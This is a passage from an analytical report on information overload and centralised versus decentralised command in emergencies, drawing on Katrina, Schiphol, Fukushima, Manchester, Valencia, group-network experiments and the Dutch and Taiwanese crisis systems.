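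The remaining possibility is that the federal centre, like the one in Baton Rouge, had more information than it could handle. At the end of the hearing, Senator Joseph Lieberman suggested that part of the problem was the "extraordinary flow of information". Nobody can measure that flow without the desks' emails. But only about seven of the known warnings reached the centre between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m., roughly one an hour, and a centre with representatives from dozens of agencies should have been able to read them. Its director was also unaware that some of his sources existed, which is a different problem from having too much to read.

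On this evidence, leaders at the federal centre mainly had too little information, and the centre's own filters caused much of the problem. Some reports never arrived, some arrived without the leaders knowing, and officials left others unread or did not believe them. The state centre mainly had more messages than it could handle. Extra staff to sort messages would have helped more in Baton Rouge than in Washington, where the existing staff needed clearer instructions about what to look for and whom to call.

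### Would better information have saved time?

Rapuano told the House committee that confirming a breach on Monday would have changed nothing, because search and rescue was already under way and nobody could repair the levees overnight. The committee disagreed, pointing out that the first federal decision to obtain buses came on Tuesday, when a FEMA official at the Superdome saw the water approaching and realised it would surround the stadium.

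The White House log records FEMA's request to evacuate the Superdome at about 10:50 a.m. on Tuesday. If the 5 p.m. report on Monday had been correct and someone had ordered buses immediately, the request could have gone out almost eighteen hours earlier, which would have helped people without enough food, water or medical care.

Earlier news of the breach would not necessarily have brought the buses eighteen hours sooner. The head of Louisiana's National Guard testified that FEMA had promised buses before the storm and again on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, but that they did not arrive until Thursday. According to the White House's review, large numbers arrived on Wednesday evening. Either way, a promise made before the storm could not have depended on news of a breach.

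The House committee also thought the government should have prepared boats and buses before the hurricane arrived. Forecasters had warned of a major storm two days ahead, and an earlier exercise had predicted that such a storm would flood most of the city. Better information on Monday could not have fully made up for the lost preparation. The Senate investigators wrote that it "may never be known for certain" how much the lack of awareness contributed to the slow federal response.

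## Has the same thing happened in other emergencies?

Some of the trouble during Hurricane Katrina was specific to Washington, where the new Department of Homeland Security was quarrelling with FEMA. Four later emergencies, in the Netherlands, Japan, Britain and Spain, show whether the same failures occur under other governments. In each case, official investigators reconstructed who knew what and when.

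### The plane crash near Schiphol, 2009

On the morning of 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 crashed in a field just short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, killing nine of the 135 people on board. Two public bodies examined the rescue. The inspectorate for public order and safety (Inspectie OOV) published *Poldercrash 25 februari 2009* (2009) within four months of the crash. The national accident investigator, the Dutch Safety Board (Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid), published *Hulpverlening na vliegtuigongeval Turkish Airlines, Haarlemmermeer, 25 februari 2009* (2010) a year later.

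The first mistake came within minutes. At least three eyewitnesses gave emergency operators the exact location, and the police desk in the regional control room knew from its first call that the plane lay outside the airport. The fire and ambulance desks were in the same room but never got the location. When the fire desk tried to check with the airport's control room, staff there cut the conversation short. Operators then chose the plan for a crash on airport grounds, so crews drove to a staging area at Schiphol, and the regional fire brigade took nearly half an hour to reach the wreck.

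The ambulance desk also failed to call out the mobile medical teams, which bring a doctor to the scene. According to the Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid, the Amsterdam team could have been in the field ten minutes after the first report. It arrived after 55 minutes, ten minutes behind a team from Rotterdam. Ambulance nurses at the wreck had asked two control rooms for doctors without result.

The crisis centres, by contrast, opened quickly. The policy team, chaired at first by the deputy mayor, was complete at 11:05, about half an hour after the crash and half an hour ahead of its target. Ten minutes later a municipal centre began work on sheltering and registering the passengers, then waited for news. At 13:03 it asked for situation reports from the operational team, which linked the field to the mayor, and at 15:37 it received two. These were the team's first two reports, prepared at 11:30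 and 14:25, so one was about four hours old and the other more than an hour old. The deputy mayor later said that the rescue had ended between three and four o'clock.

Most of the delay came from the way the teams exchanged information. Under the plans, one person, the operational leader, carried news from the operational team to the policy team, which he did by word of mouth nine times that day. The town clerk told Inspectie OOV that this overburdened the operational leader, because nobody could relay every detail from every service. Written reports might have helped, but the staff who typed them sat in another room and tried to follow the noisy meeting over a video link until about 13:45. The region emailed material to the policy team, but the team had no laptop with internet access to read it on.

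This left the teams with conflicting casualty figures. In the first few hours their records gave the number of dead as one, seven, nine and ten. At 11:30 the operational team had the correct figure of nine, but at 13:15 the municipal centre was still working with ten dead and six people trapped in the wreck. Two doctors at a sports hall, where the lightly injured were waiting, found serious injuries among them and sent everyone on to hospital. Of the 42 people who left the hall by ambulance, 19 needed hospital treatment within six hours, two of them within one. The policy team learned of the doctors' decision only afterwards, and meanwhile kept setting deadlines for a list of victims that staff could not finish because the victims had moved.

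The deputy mayor wanted complete certainty before releasing any numbers. He remembered the 1992 crash in Amsterdam's Bijlmer district, when early rumours put the dead at 1,500 and the final toll was 43. The rule was sensible for a press conference but worked less well inside the response, where hospitals needed a rough figure at once. Only six hospitals received a warning, although the plan required at least seven. Some prepared for a disaster on their own initiative, and one of those received a single patient. Another stood its staff down and then received fifteen patients unannounced.

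Wolbers and Boersma, in *Key Challenges in Crisis Management* (2019), conclude that when a Turkish Airlines aircraft crashed in Haarlemmermeer on 25 February 2009, the teams at the upper levels could not make sense of the situation in the first hours. In this report's terms, the top was blind, with hardly any backlog because almost no information was reaching it. Lower down, the operational leader and the emergency radio network were overloaded, and crews could not get through on the radio. Officials told Inspectie OOV that the local mast had room for only eleven talk groups, while ambulances had come from fourteen regions with a group each. The Dutch Safety Board's *Emergency assistance after Turkish Airlines aircraft incident, Haarlemmermeer, 25 February 2009* (2010) rejects that explanation and finds that the masts had enough capacity, but that too many people used too many groups with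 too little discipline.

No one knows whether any of this led to deaths. One victim died after the first medical team had arrived, but only the pilots had autopsies, so the Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid did not investigate whether a doctor arriving earlier would have saved that victim.

### Fukushima, 2011

At Schiphol the people at the top knew little and mostly left the rescuers alone, whereas in Japan two years later, leaders who also knew little gave orders to the people at the site.

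The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down over the following days. Emergency plans put a government centre about five kilometres from the plant in charge of coordination, but it had lost its communications and had no filters to keep out radioactive dust, so it never did the job. Three places were left to run the response: the plant, under its superintendent, Masao Yoshida; the Tokyo headquarters of its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO); and the office of the prime minister, Naoto Kan.

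Yoshida had too much to handle because several reactors were failing at once. Reactor 1 had an emergency cooling device that could run without pumps. Operators in the control room shut its valve at 18:25 on the first evening, but until nearly midnight Yoshida believed the device was still working. A government committee led by the engineer Yotaro Hatamura criticised headquarters for also missing the error. Headquarters had more people and fewer immediate tasks, so it should have been better placed to notice.

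Staff next had to release radioactive steam through a vent to keep the pressure from bursting the reactor's containment vessel. The delay had two parts, one much longer than the other.

| Event, 12 March | Time | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshida orders preparations for venting | 00:06 | |
| The government agrees | About 01:30 | 1 hour 24 minutes |
| Pressure falls, a sign that the venting has worked | About 14:30 | 13 hours |

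Getting permission from Tokyo took about a tenth of the total time. Workers spent most of the rest opening valves by hand in the dark, without power and in dangerous radiation. Prime Minister Kan's office did not know this and suspected TEPCO of stalling, so Kan flew to the plant that morning to get information directly and stayed for nearly an hour. The Japanese parliament's independent commission, chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, concluded in 2012 that the visit took up the time of staff who were fighting the accident and confused the chain of command.

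That evening Yoshida's staff began pumping seawater into reactor 1. Officials in Kan's office did not know that pumping had begun and were still discussing whether seawater might restart the nuclear reaction. A TEPCO executive stationed in the office telephoned Yoshida and told him to stop, and headquarters agreed. Yoshida quietly told his staff to carry on, then announced a halt to Tokyo over the video link. The commission noted that headquarters should have given the plant technical support but had instead passed on the wishes of the prime minister's office.

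Leaders in Tokyo therefore did not know what was happening at the plant, and their attempts to find out added to the work of its staff. How much damage this did is less clear. TEPCO later estimated that damage to reactor 1's fuel began before seven o'clock on the first evening, hours before anyone in Tokyo debated venting the reactor or cooling it with seawater. The commission blamed the disaster mainly on the company and its regulators, who had failed to prepare for a danger they could have foreseen. It also found that when the government ordered everyone within three kilometres to leave, at 21:23 on the first night, only about a fifth of the residents of the plant's host town knew there had been an accident. At least 60 hospital patients died that month from complications of the evacuation, according to the commission.

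### The Manchester Arena bombing, 2017

On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people as they left a concert at the Manchester Arena. Greater Manchester Police gave initial command of such an incident to its force duty officer, an inspector in the control room, so this one officer headed the police response for the first part of the night.

A public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir John Saunders found that the inspector, Dale Sexton, soon had more tasks than he could handle. According to the Jersey Evening Post's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’*, Saunders concluded that this affected who received information, what resources became available and what other commanders decided.

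The most damaging example was Sexton's failure to tell the ambulance and fire services that he had declared Operation Plato, the national plan for an armed terrorist moving through a public place. The plan required him to tell them because it governs where their crews may safely go. He had declared it after mistaken reports of gunshots, and Saunders thought the declaration correct given what Sexton knew. Sexton also did not keep the declaration under review, so the police did not settle whether the danger had passed.

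The other services could have learned of the declaration in several ways, but none worked. According to Police Professional's *Inquiry criticises failures of emergency services on night of Manchester bombing*, the inquiry listed among the failures that commanders had no single meeting point and that no radio channel linked the control rooms. The fire service's liaison officer tried to telephone Sexton but could not get through. Fearing a gunman, the officer gathered the fire engines at a station about three miles from the arena.

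Only one paramedic entered the scene in the first 40 minutes after the explosion, and firefighters arrived after two hours, according to IQ Magazine's *Manchester attack report slams emergency response*. A more senior police commander, who could have taken over part of Sexton's work, reached the arena 52 minutes after the explosion.

Manchester is the clearest case here of overload at the top of a command. It also shows that overload affects outgoing messages as much as incoming ones. Most accounts of overload, including Galbraith's, concern reports that wait for a decision. Sexton made the decision, but the ambulance and fire services could not act on it because they didn't know about it. A shared radio channel would have replaced several telephone calls with one announcement.

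By 2017 the police were well aware that their duty officer could be overwhelmed and had not done enough about it, according to Police Professional's *Chief constable apologises ‘unreservedly’ for ‘inadequate’ response to Manchester Arena bombing*. The journalist Ron Alalouff summarises the inquiry's view that better coordination and less caution might have saved one of the victims and possibly a second. In Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service's *Statement from Chief Fire Officer Dave Russel on the Manchester Arena Inquiry*, the chief officer called his service's response "wholly inadequate and totally ineffective".

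### The Valencia floods, 2024

On 29 October 2024, torrential rain flooded towns around the Spanish city of Valencia and killed about 230 people in the province. Many drowned in streets, ground-floor homes and underground garages in areas where little or no rain had fallen, because the water came from the hills down the Poyo, a normally dry ravine. Warning people to go upstairs would have taken little effort, and they needed only minutes to do it.

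The regional government had the power to send that warning to every mobile phone in the province. Its decision took most of a day.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:36 | Spain's weather agency issues a red warning, its highest level |
| 16:13 | The river authority emails that the flow in the Poyo is low and falling |
| 17:00 | The regional coordination meeting begins |
| 18:43 | The river authority emails that the flow has reached 1,686 cubic metres a second |
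| 20:11 | The alert goes to mobile phones |
| 20:28 | The regional president, Carlos Mazón, arrives at the crisis centre |

The alert came more than three hours after the meeting began and almost an hour and a half after the second email about the ravine. By then many of the victims were already dead. The text advised people to avoid travelling and did not tell them to move to a higher floor.

Information reached the region by several routes. The emergency telephone line took thousands of calls that day, and many callers could not get through. Each call described one flooded street or one stranded family, so somebody had to put them together to see a flood moving towards the city. The people in the coordination meeting spent much of their time on a different danger, the possible collapse of the Forata dam. Those attending by video were disconnected for about an hour from six o'clock, and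 the second email about the ravine arrived during that hour.

Regional leaders afterwards blamed an "information blackout", saying the river authority had sent them nothing about the Poyo for two and a half hours while it rose. The authority answered that its gauge readings were on a public website and that warning the population was the region's job. In 2025 Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, the judge leading the criminal investigation, rejected the blackout explanation. In her view, the officials had the forecasts, the emergency calls and live television pictures of the flooding, and the alert was late and wrong in its content. She named the region's former emergencies minister, Salomé Pradas, and Pradas's deputy, Emilio Argüeso, as suspects for causing death by negligence, which both deny. Her conclusions are provisional, and a trial court could reach others. Mazón, who had spent the afternoon at a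 long lunch, announced his resignation that November.

If the judge is right, the top of the command in Valencia was mainly slow to act. The regional leaders argue that it lacked information until 18:43, but that doesn't account for the 88 minutes afterwards. Shortly after the flood, Pradas said in a television interview that she hadn't known about the mobile phone alert system until the evening of the disaster. An official who doesn't know that a warning can go out in minutes has less reason to decide quickly whether to send one.

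### The four emergencies compared

| Emergency | Failure at the top | Main cause | Consequences, according to the inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiphol, 2009 | Blind | One person relayed nearly everything by word of mouth; control room desks did not share what they knew | Late fire engines and doctors, and days without a reliable list of victims; effect on deaths not investigated |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Blind, and intervened anyway | The planned coordination centre failed; headquarters deferred to the prime minister's office | Lost time and confusion at the plant, and late warnings to residents; the main causes lay before the accident |
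| Manchester, 2017 | Swamped | One inspector had too many tasks, a risk the force knew about | Better coordination might have saved one victim and possibly two |
| Valencia, 2024 | Slow, with a dispute over how blind | Attention on a dam, scattered reports and a late decision to send the alert | The judge's provisional view is that timely warnings would have prevented deaths |

Manchester was the only case in which the person in command was also the one with too much to do. Elsewhere the overloaded people were between the field and the leaders: the operational leader at Schiphol, Yoshida at Fukushima, and the telephone operators in Valencia. The leaders above them had time to spare. Kan was free to fly to the plant, and Schiphol's policy team had time on the first afternoon to plan the aftercare. This fits the queueing model, in which delay builds up wherever load comes closest to capacity,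 but not the picture of a leader overwhelmed by information. More advisers for the top leaders would not have helped, though a deputy for the operational leader might have.

The cases also differ in how much the failure mattered. The rescue at Schiphol went fairly well even though the policy team could not follow events, because ambulance crews could see the injured and treat them without a minister's permission. Groenendaal, Helsloot and Scholtens (2013), in *A Critical Examination of the Assumptions Regarding Centralized Coordination*, report that Amsterdam fire commanders admitted having little control over their crews in the first hours of a large emergency, but could not recall a case where this had harmed cooperation. This is weak evidence because the commanders were judging their own work, but it fits what happened in the field at Schiphol. In Valencia, the essential step was a message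 to the whole province that only the regional government could send, and nobody lower down could make up for its absence.

### Why inquiries make overload look simpler than it was

Anyone who reads these timelines knows which message mattered. Roberta Wohlstetter, an American historian, discussed this benefit of hindsight in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), her study of the Japanese attack of December 1941. She called evidence that pointed to the attack signals, and the irrelevant or misleading material around it noise. After the event, she wrote, a signal is "always crystal clear". American officials had plenty of signals, including decoded Japanese diplomatic messages, but they also had evidence for attacks on the Philippines, South-East Asia and the Soviet Union, some of which was correct. When Washington warned the army in Hawaii in late November that war was possible, the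 commander there prepared for sabotage. He had his aircraft parked close together so that they were easy to guard, which also made them easy to bomb.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured hindsight bias in 1975. He gave people descriptions of little-known historical events and asked how likely several outcomes had been. People who had been told which outcome occurred rated it as more likely than people who hadn't, and were largely unaware that the knowledge had influenced them.

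At Schiphol, the national coordination centre reported at 11:40 that one person was dead and 85 were injured, in three grades of severity. Inspectie OOV found it striking that none of the teams adopted these figures, which might have counted as verified if the ambulance services had supplied them. The number of injured was close to the 86 that Wolbers and Boersma give, but the Dutch Safety Board counts 120, and the number of dead was wrong. An official at 11:40 had no way to tell which figures to believe. In Valencia, too, the 16:13 email about a low and falling river gave officials a reason to focus elsewhere, but from 18:43 it no longer justified this.

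Some failures were avoidable even without hindsight. The police desk at Schiphol had the plane's location and only needed to say it aloud. A fair test is whether somebody could have acted better on the information available at the time, and investigators can apply it by recounting events in the order in which people learned of them. Treurniet and Wolbers (2020) did this in *Codifying a crisis*, using time-stamped computer entries from three emergencies in the Dutch town of Alphen aan den Rijn: a gas explosion, a shooting in a shopping centre and the collapse of two cranes.

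Official evaluations and the press had judged all three of those responses successful, so they help correct for another bias, which is that governments order inquiries mainly when something has gone wrong. Suppose the top is overloaded in 60 of every 100 large emergencies, and 10 of the 100 end badly. Even if overload has no effect on the outcome, about six of the ten inquiries will find it, and a reader of those reports will conclude that it causes disasters. To learn whether it does, researchers must also look at the other 90 cases. Treurniet and Wolbers found that joint decisions stalled several times in the successful responses they studied, because people exchanged facts without discussing what the facts meant for each organisation. Three cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that a response can have such problems and still succeed.

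Investigators also have interests. Inspectie OOV judged the Schiphol response "certainly satisfactory", while the Dutch Safety Board, describing much the same events, said that the response had shortcomings that should not have occurred. The inspectorate had been assessing the region's preparations since 2008 and had approved them, so a harsh verdict would have reflected badly on its own work.

The officials under investigation have more at stake, and overload is a convenient defence because nobody is at fault when a great deal happens at once, whereas disbelieving a correct report or going to lunch is a choice. The defence can also shift the blame. In Manchester it moved part of the responsibility from Inspector Sexton to the force that had left him with too many tasks. But Sexton did not use it to explain the most serious omission. He told the inquiry that he had deliberately kept Operation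 Plato from the other services because he feared they would withdraw the people treating the injured. If that is true, an extra assistant in the control room would not have changed his decision.

The best way to check a claim of information overload is to count what arrived and when, using records like the alarm records from Milford Haven. In the radio failure at Schiphol, the problem came largely from how people used the network, but crews who could not get through naturally assumed that it was too small. A bigger network would have been an expensive remedy for that problem.

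## Does spreading decisions out cure the overload?

If too many decisions reach the top, an obvious remedy is to let more people decide. Psychologists began testing versions of this idea in the late 1940s by giving groups the same task and changing who could communicate with whom.

### Wheels and circles

*Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance* (Leavitt, 1949) describes an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which a hundred undergraduates sat in groups of five around a partitioned table. Each student had a card with five symbols, and only one symbol appeared on all five cards. The group had to find that symbol by passing written notes through slots.

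Leavitt blocked some of the slots to create different patterns. In the wheel, four students could write only to the fifth, the hub. In the circle, each student could write to two neighbours, so nobody was more central than the others. The chain and the Y were less centralised than the wheel but more centralised than the circle. Five groups used each pattern, and each group had fifteen problems to solve.

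| Average of each group's best correct trial | Circle | Chain | Y | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 19.6 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Seconds | 50.4 | 53.2 | 35.4 | 32.0 |

Five people need at least eight messages, four to collect the information and four to send out the answer, and every wheel group managed with eight. The wheel's advantage in speed is less certain. Leavitt felt he had not really tested the patterns for speed because times varied so much, although the wheel's fastest trials were clearly faster than the circle's.

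In theory, the circle should have been as fast as any pattern, because neighbours who swap notes in the right order can all have the answer after three rounds, the minimum for any group of five. But the circle groups never settled on a method, and most of their members kept sending messages until they knew the answer. The wheel groups usually had a routine by the fourth or fifth problem, because only the hub could collect the information. Guetzkow and Simon (1955), in *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance*, used the same kind of task but separated solving the problems from getting organised. They found that groups with open channels could match the wheel once they were organised, but many had trouble getting there. Emergency services that can all talk to one another therefore still need to agree beforehand who will do what.

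In the circle, every student handled about as many messages as the hub of the wheel did. Each message counts twice, once for the student who wrote it and once for the student who read it. In the best trials, the hub handled eight messages per problem and the other four students in the wheel handled two each. In the circle, all five handled nearly eight each. But the hub also had to work out the answer for the group.

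Centralised networks do worse when the problems are harder. In 1964 the psychologist Marvin Shaw reviewed experiments comparing the speed of centralised and decentralised networks. Centralised networks were faster in 14 of 18 comparisons on simple problems, but decentralised networks were faster in all 18 on complex ones, such as arithmetic problems with several steps. Shaw attributed this to saturation, meaning that on a hard problem the person at the hub cannot keep up with reading messages, answering questions, solving the problem and passing on the result.

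This fits what happens to a commander who receives too many exceptions, but the evidence is limited. In *A Simulation Study of One and Two Level Hierarchical Communication Networks*, Shane wrote that twenty years of such experiments had given inconsistent results on how quickly groups solved problems, and suspected that the sessions, of sixty problems or fewer, had been too short. A pilot study by Crino, White and Porfert, in *Simulation*, used a more realistic task, a computerised business game played by telephone from separate offices. The chain outperformed the wheel, though a pilot study is only weak evidence.

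In a mathematical model by Arenas and colleagues, a star-shaped network works best when few problems arrive, and a network that spreads the work evenly works best when many do. Under one additional assumption, no intermediate structure is ever best, so the ideal structure changes abruptly as the load rises. If real organisations behave like this, a command centre that works well on ordinary days may need a completely different structure in a disaster, not just slightly looser rules.

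### Crisis teams in experiments

Schraagen, Huis in 't Veld and de Koning (2010) tested teams on a problem closer to crisis command. Eighty people in 32 teams read messages about an incident in a tunnel and had to decide whether it was an accident or an attack and, if it was an attack, who was responsible. Teams without a hierarchy were faster than hierarchical ones, and more accurate when the scenario was difficult. However, the two types of team also differed in size and in how they divided information and tasks, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

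*Improving situation awareness in crisis response teams* (Van de Walle, Brugghemans and Comes, 2016) studied teams of experienced professionals at three Belgian fire and rescue schools. Each team had a coordinator and commanders for police, fire and medical services, and spent 50 minutes responding to either a derailed train leaking hazardous materials near a group of boy scouts or a firebomb attack on a crowded bar.

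The experiment varied two things. Either each message went directly to the service concerned, or all messages went to the coordinator, who passed them on. Some teams also received a summary every five minutes, which only repeated what they had already been told. There were sixteen team sessions, four for each combination.

Every ten minutes, the participants rated how much the situation demanded of them, how much attention they had to spare, and how well they understood what was happening, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers combined these into a score for situation awareness:

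score = understanding + spare attention − demand

The score can run from −5 to 13.

| Who received the messages | Summary every five minutes? | Average score, whole team | Average score, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each service | No | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Each service | Yes | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Coordinator | No | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Coordinator | Yes | 3.5 | 0.7 |

Sending everything through the coordinator raised the team's score when there were no summaries. Summaries alone may also have helped, but the difference in the whole team's score could be due to chance. With both, the benefit disappeared and the coordinators did worst of all. They rated the demands on them at 6.75 out of 7. They were already reading and forwarding every message, and the summary gave them one more thing to read.

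Two experienced crisis managers watched each session but didn't notice how much the coordinators were struggling. On average, they rated the teams' understanding highest in the combination where the coordinators struggled most. A minister who visits a crisis centre and sees regular summaries and a coordinator in charge may be misled in the same way.

These scores measure how people felt, which may differ from how much they knew or how well they decided. Each coordinator average also comes from only four people, who gave five ratings each. The analysis treats these as twenty independent measurements, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Even so, the experiment gives little support to a general rule for or against centralising, because the coordinator helped the team only until the coordinator had too much to read.

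### When crises decentralise themselves

Real organisations don't always choose between a centre and a network. In a 1993 article that appears in Boin (2008), *Crisis Management*, Paul 't Hart, Uriel Rosenthal and Alexander Kouzmin re-examined the belief that crises concentrate decisions at the top. They found many examples of this, but also seven other patterns.

In some crises, people lower down took over decisions that officially belonged higher up. In December 1975, South Moluccan gunmen were holding hostages on a train at Wijster in the Netherlands when another group seized the Indonesian consulate in Amsterdam. Government plans put terrorism under national control, but the ministers' crisis centre was already under great pressure from the train siege, so the mayor of Amsterdam took a prominent part in managing the consulate siege. During the riots of the early 1980s, Dutch police commanders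 were supposed to request reinforcements through the mayor and the provincial governor, in consultation with the Home Office. This took too long, so they called one another and got permission afterwards.

Decentralisation can also be planned in advance. American presidents since Eisenhower have authorised some military commanders to launch a nuclear counterattack if an attack on Washington leaves nobody there to give the order. They have done so because a single command centre is easy to destroy.

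In other cases, nobody took over. During unrest in Amsterdam in June 1966, staff brought Mayor Van Hall notes saying that a crowd was attacking a newspaper's offices. He ignored the notes and didn't tell the advisers in the room what was in them. At the Heizel stadium in Brussels in 1985, police officers watched fighting between football supporters grow worse for about 25 minutes before a panic that killed 39 people. Their orders didn't cover the situation, and a rigid hierarchy left the decision to a commander they couldn't reach and didn't allow them to contact anyone higher.

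't Hart and colleagues suggested that time pressure and the organisation's normal habits explain much of the difference. When there is little time, leaders of a rigid organisation will try to take more control, while people in the field may freeze. In a more flexible organisation, leaders will give up control and people on the spot will act. They offered these as hypotheses for others to test. They chose their cases to show that alternatives to centralisation exist, so the cases can't show how common each alternative is.

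They also do not show that people in the field decide better. Operators improvised during the accidents at Three Mile Island and Bhopal without reducing the danger, and some police units in the American riots of the 1960s used excessive force after their command structures broke down. But in 1989, East German border guards facing a huge crowd opened the Berlin Wall without a clear order and may have prevented a massacre.

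### The Coast Guard and Taiwan

The US Coast Guard's response to Hurricane Katrina is one of the strongest examples of decentralised action. The Coast Guard was already lifting people from roofs while officials in Washington were still unsure whether the levees had broken. It rescued or evacuated more than 33,000 people.

Coast Guard crews could do this because a principle called on-scene initiative lets them act within the scope of their duties without waiting for orders. The service had moved helicopters and boats out of the storm's path beforehand and brought in others from around the country. Crews from different stations had trained in the same procedures, so they could fly together without long discussions. The Coast Guard's report of a broken levee reached the federal crisis centre on Monday afternoon and made no difference there, but its crews could act without the centre's confirmation.

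Rescuing a family from a roof also suits this kind of organisation, because the crew can see the family, has the equipment, and rarely needs to know what is happening two miles away. But a helicopter crew that put people down on dry ground couldn't also provide buses, food and a shelter in another city, and some survivors waited for many hours at a motorway junction. The House of Representatives committee on the disaster called the rescues a great success but found poor coordination between the Coast Guard, the National Guard and other rescuers.

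Search teams did have one simple way to coordinate without a centre. They painted an X on each house they had searched, with the date, the team and what they had found, so the next team could read it at the door. In their work on emergency response, Groenendaal and colleagues use the term stigmergy for coordination through traces that people leave in their surroundings. A mark on a wall adds no messages to anyone's inbox, but it helps only people who pass the house.

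Taiwan's response to COVID-19 in early 2020 was much more centralised. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, the government had created the legal basis for a Central Epidemic Command Center. It activated the centre on 20 January, a day before Taiwan confirmed its first case. The centre brought together the ministries responsible for health, borders, transport, schools and industry, and the health minister soon took charge. Wang, Ng and Brook (2020), in the medical journal *JAMA*, counted at least 124 measures that Taiwan took in about five weeks.

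One of the most useful measures in Taiwan's Covid-19 response was linking the national health insurance database to immigration records, so that doctors could see whether a patient had recently travelled to an affected area. No clinic could have done this alone. The government also took control of the supply of face masks and rationed them through pharmacies. By the end of 2020, Taiwan, with about 23 million people, had recorded roughly 800 cases and seven deaths.

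The centre took 124 measures in five weeks, or three or four a day. Many were complicated, but it usually had hours or days to make a decision, and early border controls kept the number of cases small. Taiwan also had other advantages, including being an island and having a population that remembered SARS. Its record shows that a central command can cope with a serious crisis, but not that centralisation kept deaths low.

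The same centre fell behind in May 2021, when an outbreak produced hundreds of cases a day and test results arrived faster than laboratories and officials could process them. On 22 May, the centre announced 321 new local cases and added 400 backlogged cases from previous days. Until then, the official daily figures had understated how quickly the outbreak was growing.

### Decisions that need a centre

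Scarcity is the strongest reason for keeping some decisions at the top. In spring 2020, American states competed with one another and with the federal government to buy ventilators. Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York compared it to bidding on eBay against the other states. Each governor was acting sensibly for one state, but together they raised the price without increasing the immediate supply.

A centre can also stop people from undoing one another's work. Boin, 't Hart and colleagues (2016), in *Decision Making and Coordinating*, describe the problem after suicide bombers killed 52 people in London on 7 July 2005. With the underground closed and the roads jammed, rescue workers had trouble moving around the city and people couldn't get home. Restarting public transport would have helped both, but there might have been more bombs on the trains and buses. If each operator decided alone, one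 might send crowds towards a station that another had just closed.

Some dangers are visible only from the centre. Suppose ten hospitals each admit one patient with an unusual pneumonia. A single case may not be worth a telephone call, but a centre that receives all ten reports can see an outbreak. The centre needs to receive the reports, recognise the pattern and tell the hospitals, but it doesn't need to decide what every hospital should do.

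Who makes a decision should therefore depend on what it affects. The fire officer in the flooded English town can safely decide how to enter the care home, because that affects little outside it. Someone higher up should decide which town gets the only military helicopter. If a county leaves local decisions to its districts, its commander has more time for those that affect several towns, as long as the districts have the people and equipment to act. Galbraith's self-contained units are based on the same idea.

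But a slow crisis doesn't always suit centralised command. 't Hart and colleagues expected rivalry between agencies to grow when there is more time, because urgency no longer forces them to put their disputes aside. Officials at the centre may then defend their own departments and take as long to agree as the network that the centre replaced.

### The Dutch attempt to share everything

The Netherlands has tried to give everyone the same information without making one person relay it. In March 2005, a government advisory committee reported that in several large emergencies, information had reached people late or not at all, often because officials passed it on by word of mouth. Senior commanders sometimes debated problems that crews in the field had already solved.

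The Dutch adopted netcentric working, an idea from the British and American armed forces, in which units share a live picture of the battlefield and each decides what to do in line with the commander's overall aim. From 2007, several Dutch regions tried out software that combined a map with text pages. Each emergency service updated its own page, and a main page showed what everybody needed to know. The 2010 law on safety regions required each region to produce a shared picture within a set time and to have an information manager at each level of command.

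The system has helped emergency services that know one another understand what is happening, but keeping the shared picture current has been harder than sharing it. By the time information managers have combined the accounts, the situation has often changed, and readers have trouble telling which entries are out of date. People also prefer receiving information to providing it. In six disaster exercises at the Port of Rotterdam in 2007, relief workers paid more attention to what they needed from others than to what others needed from them.

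The network then grew as water boards, drinking water companies and energy suppliers joined the fire, police and medical services. COVID-19 brought in many more organisations that had never worked together. To see the difficulty, suppose each organisation posts ten updates an hour and spends 30 seconds reading each update from the others.

| Organisations | Updates each must read per hour | Reading time per hour |
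|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 20 minutes |
| 10 | 90 | 45 minutes |
| 20 | 190 | 95 minutes |

With twenty organisations, nobody can keep up. A single coordinator reading all 200 updates would have failed too, but now twenty people are overloaded instead of one. They may also misunderstand updates from outside their field, since a police officer, for example, can't easily judge a report on water pressure. Sharing only the updates that affect another organisation would reduce the load, but somebody would again have to decide which ones to pass on.

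Sharing information didn't settle who should decide, either. In the armed forces, a commander sets the aim, but a mayor, a water board and an electricity company have different legal duties and may want different things even when they agree on the facts. Dutch agencies with the same information have sometimes given the public conflicting advice. Civilian services still have no good equivalent of the military practice of units coordinating themselves around a common aim.

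Some of the reforms centralised decisions instead. Boin and colleagues trace this trend and conclude that it is hard to say whether crises are now better managed.

### Ways to unload a centre

Most governments keep a centre and try to reduce what reaches it. One common method is to exchange liaison officers, who work in another organisation's centre and answer questions on behalf of their own. For example, suppose a duty officer can settle ten matters an hour and receives nine, and each takes an hour on average, including the wait. If a liaison officer settles two of the nine, the average falls to 20 minutes.

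Liaison works only if the liaison officer can settle matters and has a way to reach people. It failed at Schiphol, where too much depended on one overloaded person, and in Manchester, where the fire service's liaison officer couldn't get through by telephone. The belief that it usually succeeds rests mainly on doctrine and the experience of people who have done the job.

Reporting only exceptions could reduce the load more. Suppose 200 shelters, pumping stations and hospitals report to a centre every hour, and each report takes 30 seconds to read. Reading one hour's reports takes 100 minutes. If sites report only when something is wrong, and something is wrong at one in twenty, the reading takes five minutes.

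In a disaster, though, something may be wrong at 120 of the 200 sites, and reading the reports takes an hour again. Industrial alarm systems also report only exceptions, but that didn't protect the operators at Milford Haven from overload. Reporting only exceptions therefore works best while the emergency is small. A centre preparing for a larger one needs to decide which exceptions it will ignore when many arrive together.

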